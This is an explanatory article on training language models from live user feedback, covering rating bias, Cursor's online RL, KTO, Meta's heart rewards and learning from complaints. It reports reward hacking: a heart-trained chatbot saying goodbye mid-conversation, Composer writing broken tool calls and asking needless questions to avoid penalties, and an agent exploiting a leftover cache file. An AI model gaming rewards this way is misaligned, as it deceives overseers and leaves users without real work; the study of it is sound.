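The best detectors scored about 33, so they were right roughly one time in three. One of them was BERT-small, a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. It scored 33.1 when it saw only the user's message and 32.0 when it saw only the chatbot's reply, so the user's reaction added almost nothing to what this detector could guess from the reply. GPT-5.1, a far larger model that got instructions but no training on the data, scored about 26.

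GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20 when it was shown both the reply and the reaction. In one case, a user who was building a search function moved on to the next piece of code, and the GPT models interpreted the change of subject as dissatisfaction, though the user had reported none.

Changes in a user's style helped anomaly detectors, which convert messages into lists of numbers and look for the ones that stand out. The best of these detectors scored 20.0 with only the user's latest message and 32.8 when it also had the user's previous message. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and, after seeing the result, typed only "SHORTER". That word alone is weak evidence of dissatisfaction, but it looks curt after a full request. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to spot with the previous message averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that stood out under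 several conditions, and their style differed more from the message before.

This doesn't establish that a change of style generally means displeasure. Saito and colleagues compared two groups of dissatisfied messages, and they selected one group because adding the previous message had raised its score. Messages that differ from the previous one would tend to end up in that group anyway. Dissatisfaction also occurred without a change of style. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then, in almost identical words, for "5 more", though they had marked the reply in between as dissatisfying.

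The advantage of including the previous message did not reappear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples contained only 20, 6 and 26 conversations. In a Japanese example, the user told the chatbot it was wrong and that they meant the programme currently on television. Any of the schemes described above would count this as a correction, and so as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

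### Who reacts, and who stays silent

Even a perfect detector would find only the reactions that people give, and people who react differ from people who don't. Suppose that 1,000 users each read one reply and 100 of them dislike it. If 10 per cent of the dissatisfied users and 1 per cent of the satisfied ones rate the reply, the developer gets 10 thumbs-down and 9 thumbs-up. In general, the share of negative ratings is

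$$\frac{p\,r_d}{p\,r_d + (1-p)\,r_s}$$

where $p$ is the true share of dissatisfied users, and $r_d$ and $r_s$ are the shares of dissatisfied and satisfied users who rate. Here the result is 53 per cent, although only 10 per cent of users were dissatisfied. If a redesign of the page doubled the number of satisfied users who bother to rate, the figure would fall to 36 per cent without any change in the replies. Positive buttons, such as the Love reaction that Meta has used for training, have the same weakness.

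An A/B test removes much of this distortion because both versions go to people with the same mix of habits. It fails if a new version changes who reacts, for example by being so friendly that users feel rude pressing thumbs-down.

There is little evidence about who rates chatbot replies. Wang and colleagues write that raters often hold extreme opinions, but they don't measure this. In *Constraining Participation*, 94 people said they had used the feedback features to comment on their particular use of ChatGPT, and 32 said they had used them to express social or ethical concerns about it. A thumbs-down from the second group may express disapproval of the company or the technology, regardless of the reply's quality.

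Studies of typed reactions also miss some users, because a conversation with only one user message can't contain a reaction to the reply. Most of WildChat's roughly one million conversations are of this kind. GPT-4 labelled 13,582 conversations as dissatisfied, which is 9 per cent of those that Shi and colleagues examined but only about 1.4 per cent of the whole collection. At Google, about a third of the conversations ended after one message, some because the user had an answer and others because the user had decided that the chatbot was useless.

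People also continue conversations without objecting to the chatbot's errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which other researchers had marked 48 errors. The users gave negative feedback only 11 times. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally, which would make them quicker to object. The 2019 users may also have missed some of the errors. In either case, training that treated their silence as approval would have rewarded many wrong answers.

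### Search clicks and eBay's stars

Interpreting users' silence was a problem for search engines long before it was one for chatbots. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked people's eye movements while they searched with Google. For some participants, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the order of the first ten. People still tended to click near the top of the list, even when a better result was lower down. Clicks therefore depended partly on a link's position, and people often left a link unclicked only because they hadn't looked at it.

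Clicks were more reliable as comparisons between search results. When someone skipped the first result and clicked on the third, they had usually seen the first and thought it less promising. Preferences inferred this way matched people's explicit judgements about 80 per cent of the time. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot log is a user who rejects one version of a reply and welcomes the next, because the same person has judged both. Wang and colleagues found only 491 such cases in WildFeedback's 88,920 conversations.

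Users' deliberate ratings aren't always a better signal than their behavior. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve eBay's translations of product titles with users' one-to-five-star ratings, but the ratings were too unreliable to bring any significant improvement. The researchers had more success with searches. When a shopper typed a query in their own language and then clicked on a product, the words of the query suggested how to translate the product's title into that language. Training on these words, which shoppers hadn't intended as feedback, improved the translations.

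## What can a bare verdict of good or bad achieve in a live product?

A code completion tool gets a verdict on nearly everything it shows, whereas chatbot developers have to guess what most users thought of a reply. The tool proposes an edit while a programmer types, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Cursor, a code editor, has used these verdicts to train its completion model, Tab. Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but all the work described here came out under the old name.

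Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in September 2025. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody can predict from the code what the programmer will do next, and a wrong guess is only a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter that blocks suggestions with a low estimated chance of acceptance. Cursor wanted to train the model itself not to make them. In its simplified account, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

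If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if $p$ is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets −0.15. Developers can set any other threshold $t$ by giving a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. The choice of threshold depends on how many unwanted suggestions are acceptable for each useful one, which in Cursor's example is three.

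Nobody has to supply $p$, because the policy gradient makes suggestions more likely in situations where users accept more than one in four, and less likely elsewhere. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The calculation needs on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being updated. Suppose users keep rejecting a certain kind of suggestion and an update nearly eliminates it. The old log still contains thousands of those rejections, and training on them again would penalize suggestions the model now rarely makes. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. In 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

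The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted by far fewer unwanted ones. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

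GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, got a similar result without training on live verdicts. The new model it released for edit suggestions in November 2025 showed suggestions 24.5 per cent less often, and their acceptance rate was 26.5 per cent higher. GitHub had refined its models with a large language model as the grader, and used live users only to test whether a finished candidate was good enough to release.

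### What a rejected suggestion means

A programmer may reject good code because it appeared at the wrong moment. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports a trial in which developers accepted 4.9 per cent of suggestions that appeared immediately. They accepted 15.4 per cent when the tool waited for a fixed time first, and 18.6 per cent when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The three phases ran one after another, without random assignment, so other things may have changed too, but coincidence seems unlikely to explain a threefold rise. The effect of timing matters less for Tab, because its reward also covers the decision to suggest something at that moment. Anyone who used the same rejections to learn what good code looks like would be misled.

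Acceptance is also easy to raise in useless ways. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It also began to count the accepted characters that stayed in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then made completions too long and filled them with comments, so GitHub had to penalise the comments.

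Rejecting a code suggestion doesn't show what the programmer wanted, but the code they type next often does. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used that code as training data at the Chinese company Tencent. Their system stores the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working at that spot, and treats the code now between the two as the right answer. A second language model shortens it to the length of a single suggestion. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The result shows that a product can collect directive feedback from people who don't intend to give any, but it doesn't measure how much better a correction is than a verdict, because the comparison was with a model trained on fixed data, not one trained on rejections.

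### Learning from replies judged one at a time

Many developers can't release a new model every two hours. They want to train on stored replies, some of which users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The most popular method for stored feedback, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs preference pairs, which a lone thumbs-down doesn't provide.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found a way to learn from such single verdicts. The full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. KTO builds this shape into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

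$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big)\right] & \text{for a reply marked good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big)\right] & \text{for a reply marked bad} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Before training starts, the developer keeps a copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\rho$ compares the current model's probability of giving reply $a$ in conversation $s$ with the copy's. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed, positive if it has risen, and negative if it has fallen. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the copy. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens out. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad replies count.

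Training should make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, in both cases by more than the model's general drift. Once a reply's probability has moved far enough, training should stop adjusting it.

For a 650-token reply that a user marked as bad, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda_U = 1$ and no general drift, $\rho$ starts at 0 and the loss at 0.5. If training makes each token about 1.5 per cent less likely, $\rho$ falls to −10 and the loss to 0.27. When each token is about 7 per cent less likely, $\rho$ is −50, the loss is below 0.01, and the loss curve is so flat that the reply affects the parameters only about 1/38 as strongly as it did at first.

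The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude solutions. If a model made one well-liked reply more likely by making every cheerful reply more likely, $z_0$ would rise along with $\rho$ and the loss would barely change. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked reply from others. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed $z_0$, scores on two reasoning tests dropped by about four points each.

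Weighting good and bad replies differently helps with lopsided feedback, which is common in real products. When there is one good reply for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good reply 10 to 15 times as heavily as each bad one. They tested this by discarding 90 per cent of the good examples used to train a seven-billion-parameter model, and it still did better than a model trained with DPO on the complete pairs.

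Across models with one billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one comparison, the KTO model solved 53.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and the DPO model solved 40 per cent. In another, KTO was trained on only one reply per request, so its data contained no pairs. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers above the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the DPO model. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO did about as well with 72 per cent less data.

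The flat ends of the curve protect KTO against some mistaken verdicts. If many complaints have already made a certain kind of answer very unlikely, a single thumbs-up for such an answer has almost no effect. Usually that user pressed the wrong button or has odd tastes. But the answer may also have been right for an unusual case, such as a rare combination of medicines, and then KTO learns almost nothing from an important verdict. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They recommend KTO when feedback comes as single verdicts, especially when most are good or most are bad, and expect DPO to do better with pairs that contain little noise or contradiction. When users contradict each other, KTO with equal weights favors the majority's preference.

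In all of these experiments, the researchers took verdicts from existing preference pairs rather than a live product, treating the winner as good and the loser as bad. Every reply had therefore been judged by a person or model assigned to do so. The method removes the need for pairs, but it can't correct for users who stay silent or press thumbs-down for reasons unrelated to the reply. It has remained in use, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token.

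### Meta's hearts

Meta has tried using live users' verdicts on a large scale, but with praise rather than criticism. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the company's chatbot to earn Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent better odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent better odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent worse odds.

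They first trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, of which 100,000 had one. Like KTO's data, these are single verdicts. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such data instead of pairs was about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two replies, and that the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

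However, satisfied users often don't leave a heart. If users dislike 50 replies in 1,000 and give a heart to one, the other 949 satisfied people who didn't react. Those replies get the same label as the 50 bad ones, so 95 per cent of the "negative" examples are fine. The reward model therefore learns which replies attract hearts rather than which ones annoy people. Han and colleagues found that it gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages and to farewells, was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and sometimes marked down correct refusals.

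It was very good at its narrow task. The researchers had it score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 requests, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, though, so the test did not show what would happen once a version was trained that way.

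Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million requests in a live A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
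| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Per million replies, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

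Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Those percentages don't mean much, because the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, and only differences between such scores matter. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that judges would prefer the aggressive version's typical reply to the baseline's about 44 per cent of the time instead of 50. Safety got worse by about as much with the moderate weight as with the aggressive one.

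The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual company. The aggressive version also often signed off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't ending the conversation, and it said goodbye repeatedly in response to gibberish. One heart-trained version answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

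This is reward hacking, and it arose because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to treat a farewell as a sign of a happy user, so the chatbot said goodbye even when the user wasn't happy.

The goodbyes can't account for much of the increase in hearts, though. If messages with "bye" still drew hearts at twice the rate of others, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase total hearts by only about 2 per cent, and the actual increase was 28 per cent. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to judge. It may have served some lonely users better. But a chatbot can also be warm by telling people what they want to hear, and in the same year OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update, trained partly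 on thumbs ratings, that flattered its users.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the smaller weight. For later work, they suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, which would still reward a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

An earlier experiment at Meta and New York University had the opposite result because it rewarded the opposite behaviour. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) treated leaving as a sign of dissatisfaction. The researchers used 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot to train a program to predict whether a user would reply to a message. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidates for each turn, and the program chose the one it rated most likely to get a reply. The share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent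 and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent, perhaps because people tend to reply to provocation. Human judges liked the messages no better than the original chatbot's.

When the program instead looked for messages likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5 per cent and judges preferred the result. Pang and colleagues never changed the chatbot's parameters, so choosing among its existing replies was enough to change its behaviour for better or worse. One signal led BlenderBot to keep people talking by annoying them, and hearts later led Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too soon. In both cases the developers had picked a plausible sign of satisfaction, and the chatbot did more of whatever produced that sign.

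### Training a coding agent on its users

Cursor next used live reactions to train Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Users may keep Composer's edit, remove it or send an annoyed message. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It then runs coding tests to check whether the new version has got worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good.

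The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Old data would make learning harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report needing large batches to see any progress.

Federico Cassano, who led research on a later version, Composer 2, calls the live method inefficient in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, partly because processors stand idle while Cursor waits for reactions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks adds that in a simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can compare good attempts with bad ones. A live user asks once and gets one attempt, so a complaint may mean that the agent did badly or that the task was very hard, and only averaging over many users separates the two. Bad experiments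 also do more harm when a customer has to put up with them. Cassano points out that the model has to be good before live training starts, since people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

In an A/B test, live training of Composer 1.5 reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates. If its users complained in about 7 per cent of messages, as the Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues did, the rate would have dropped to about 6.8 per cent. Detecting such a small difference takes around 220,000 messages for each version, by the usual rule of thumb. Cursor can easily collect that many, but most companies would struggle to measure the improvement, let alone train on it.

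The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster. People who wait less may complain less, so better code may not explain the whole improvement.

### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer also learned ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. To act on a user's computer, it has to write a tool call, a command in a fixed format. Cursor originally treated invalid calls as technical faults and threw away any example that contained one. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

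The same arithmetic that made Tab useful explains why Composer learned to make broken calls. Suppose a successful edit earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success. Trying earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns zero because the example is discarded. Penalising failed attempts makes everything else more likely, including broken calls, and there was no penalty to make those less likely again. Cursor wanted Tab to earn zero for doing nothing, because programmers can simply go on typing, but a user who has asked an agent for a piece of work wants something done. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

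Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This loophole was harder to close than the first because good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of conversations with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

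Cursor hasn't published the new formula, but the example above shows why the size of the penalty for asking matters. If a question carries a penalty of 0.5, asking is better than trying only when the chance of success is below 25 per cent. A penalty of 1 would stop all questions, including the useful ones. Someone at Cursor therefore has to decide how often an agent should ask, because that can't be worked out from users' verdicts on finished edits.

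Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted trick points to a problem that can be fixed.

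The part about definition is true but doesn't help, because it is unclear whether the reward captures what users want. Their own examples also weaken the argument. Both tricks kept a failure out of the reward, so training could not use users' annoyance to correct the behaviour. Cursor's engineers found the problem with the questions by watching the editing rate. Meta's experience also counts against the argument. Live users gave the aggressive version more hearts than any other, and Han and colleagues discovered the compulsive goodbyes by reading replies. Meta's test was easier to fool than Cursor's, because users could reward a reply with a heart but had no way to take one away.

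Monitoring can catch tricks without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the agent found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. Cursor's monitoring tools exposed this, although the agent had succeeded if judged by the score alone.

Complaints on Cursor's forum support a weaker version of the company's argument, that real users will report a trick if it is visible and irritating. In August 2026 a customer, Dan_B, complained in *Total non-starter* that the product had started asking needless questions in every new chat. Other users complained too, including one who had been asked whether to continue and given two identical options for yes. A member of staff called it a known problem with the models' behaviour. The complaints don't show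 that live training was to blame, since Dan_B was using a mode that switches between several models and another user reported that Composer 2.5 didn't have the problem. These users described the problem in written posts, so a person reading the forum could see what was wrong.

Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between user reactions. Each verdict will then cover a finished piece of work, which is easier for the user to judge, but it will also cover far more steps. One call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of good calls will hardly change the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore supplemented the overall reward with short written hints, inserted where the agent went wrong.

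## What is gained when users put the complaint into words?

Users often write such hints themselves. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to answer YES or NO to "Is water wet?" and gets the reply "YES, water is wet." A thumbs-down might mean that the user disagrees about water, dislikes capital letters or wanted a single word. If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", it is clear that they wanted a single word.

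The chatbot learned in pretraining what "only" means and what a one-word answer looks like, so this complaint just has to indicate which of the many things the model can already do was the right one. In the earlier example of ten two-way choices about pension answers, a user who writes "put the date first" immediately settles one choice for that user. A learner given only verdicts needed 800 rated answers to detect the effect of the same choice.

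A chatbot that reads "I said YES or NO only" will usually get the next answer right. But the complaint affects only that conversation, so the next person who asks for a yes or no may also get a full sentence. Making the correction last requires training.

An early method used people's words only to tell whether they approved of the model's last move. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, paid people to play a picture game with an eight-billion-parameter model. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes. The human described three to five of them over several turns, and the model selected or deselected shapes. Comments such as "good" or "deselect the last one" also showed whether the model's previous move was right. After each round of about 330 games, the researchers had the original model label these comments as positive or negative, or in some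 versions neutral, and used the labels to retrain the model that played the game. Over six rounds, the share of games that ended with exactly the right shapes selected rose from 31 to 82 per cent.

The model could recognise a complaint while it was still bad at the game, because "not again" means much the same in any task. But the most successful of the six versions trained only on moves that people had welcomed. It discarded the complaints, including those that identified the wrong shape.

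### A reward for every word

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the content of the complaint as well. Their method has the model score its old reply a second time, with the complaint added to the original request as a "future user message". The model writes nothing new. It only calculates how probable each token of the old reply would have been if it had known what the user was about to say. The change in the logarithm of that probability becomes the token's reward:

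$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{with}} - \log p_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability of the reply's token number $i$, given the conversation and the tokens before it, and $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is its probability when the model also sees the user's follow-up message. Both come from the same parameters, so any difference between them is due to the complaint. With made-up probabilities, the reply about water might get these rewards:

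| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma gets nearly all the blame, since that is where the reply stopped following the instruction. After the comma, "water is wet" is the natural continuation, with or without the complaint. A thumbs-down would have given the same −1 to all five tokens, including the correct "YES".

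The second scoring also shows what should have replaced the comma. If the complaint raises the probability of ending the reply after "YES" from 0.35 to 0.96, training can move the policy towards ending there. Distillation means training one model to match the word probabilities of another, usually a stronger one. Here the model is trained without the complaint to match its own probabilities with the complaint in view, so the method is called self-distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that rewarding only the tokens in the reply gives the same update on average as matching all the probabilities, if the model wrote the reply itself.

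The main experiment started with about 20,000 WildFeedback conversations. Removing the roughly 6,000 without a follow-up message left 14,000, which contained about 50,000 replies with a user's reaction. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written these replies, so the models in the experiment were scoring another model's text and the update was only an approximation. A second run used 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

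| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | After WildFeedback | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B, before | After WildFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preference of an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
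| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The smaller model improved most on the judge's preferences but got worse at mathematics and coding. The larger model also got worse at both after training on random conversations. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3, gained less than two points on every test. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that weaker models interpret the follow-ups less reliably. Many of the changes are smaller than one point, and the researchers give no margins of error for them.

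Imitating the logged replies can't explain the gains. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model only to copy those replies, its score with the AI judge fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But the better results depend on filtering. WildFeedback keeps only about 3 per cent of WildChat, selected with help from GPT-4, which checked for signs of feedback. When trained on random conversations, which are what a chatbot collects, the larger model gained 1.4 points with the judge and 0.6 on instructions.

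The method doesn't need a separate program to decide whether a message is a complaint. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then typed "What is 27*4?". The question was unrelated to the email, so the probabilities barely changed and every reward was close to zero. When another user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it goes wrong. The researchers also saw some changes of subject produce a weak positive reward.

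A relevant but mistaken complaint is more dangerous than an irrelevant one. If a pensioner rejects a correct figure and the complaint lowers the probability the model assigns to that figure, the figure gets a negative reward, and other pensioners may then get a wrong one. Users can also exploit this. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign messages from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the instructions for the second scoring.

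Some complaints are right for one person and wrong for others, such as the user's late request that a pasta recipe be vegan. One solution is to train a separate copy of the model for each user. In a simulation, a copy of the smaller Qwen model adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, an AI judge preferred the copy's answers to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the copy soon adapted. The larger Qwen model served as both the user and the judge, and as judge it was instructed to ignore whether answers were correct.

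### How much do the words add?

A developer can also use complaints to build preference pairs. In DRIFT, Wang and colleagues take a reply that a real user disliked as the worse half and have the current model write a fresh reply as the better half. When it writes the fresh reply, the model sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better. Training then uses direct preference optimization:

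$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the disliked reply, $y^+$ is the fresh reply and $y^-$ is the disliked one. The other symbols mean the same as in KTO. When training starts, both fractions are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the fresh reply by 5 and lowers that of the disliked one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

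Wang and colleagues assume that the fresh reply is better often enough, but nobody checks. They generate fresh replies in every round so that the reply treated as better in each pair improves along with the model. Before the first round, they train the model on the 491 cases in which a user rejected one reply and welcomed the next.

The DRIFT paper compares its method with two other ways of making pairs. SPIN uses replies that satisfied users as the better half and the model's own replies as the worse half. In IterDPO, the current model writes both halves, the better one with the complaint in view and the worse one without it. DRIFT and IterDPO trained on about 11,000 complaints, while SPIN had only about 4,000 replies that had satisfied users. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 models with seven and fourteen billion parameters after two rounds.

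| | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| IterDPO | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6 | 45.3 |

WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. SPIN probably did badly because the satisfied users had been talking to older chatbots. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained a newer model to copy replies from older chatbots.

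DRIFT's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. When all methods used about 4,000 examples, the larger model scored 48.3 on AlpacaEval after two rounds of IterDPO and 46.8 after two rounds of DRIFT. DRIFT also made the larger model's WildBench replies about a fifth longer, and AI judges tend to favour long replies. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the larger model gained 1.3 points instead of 8.7, and the smaller one gained 3.0 instead of 9.0. A different model, Gemma-3-12B, gained one point on WildBench in the first round and lost nearly all of it in the second.

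Wang and colleagues also tested whether the complaint mattered. They removed the complaint, the disliked reply and the instruction to improve from the prompt used to generate fresh replies. The smaller model then scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7, though after the first round the version without the complaint was slightly ahead. IterDPO also did better without the complaint. They then ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. The larger model reached 59.3 on WildBench, one point more than with real complaints.

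The content of users' complaints contributed little to DRIFT's gains. The complaints may still have helped by identifying which old replies to train the model away from. That is uncertain too, because older chatbots' replies may often have been worse than what a Qwen2.5 model would write, whether or not anyone complained. Repeating the training with old replies that drew no complaint would show how much the users' displeasure added.

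Liu and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind, though with imitation instead of preference pairs. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new replies to three sets of 20,000 requests. For the first set they chose requests at random. In the other two, a user had complained about the original reply, and GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint in only one of them. Liu and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to answer the original request with the new reply. They tested them on the 80 short questions of MT-Bench and on 500 longer requests from WildBench. These are the results for requests from WildChat:

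| Training replies | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Long requests, Vicuna | Long requests, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

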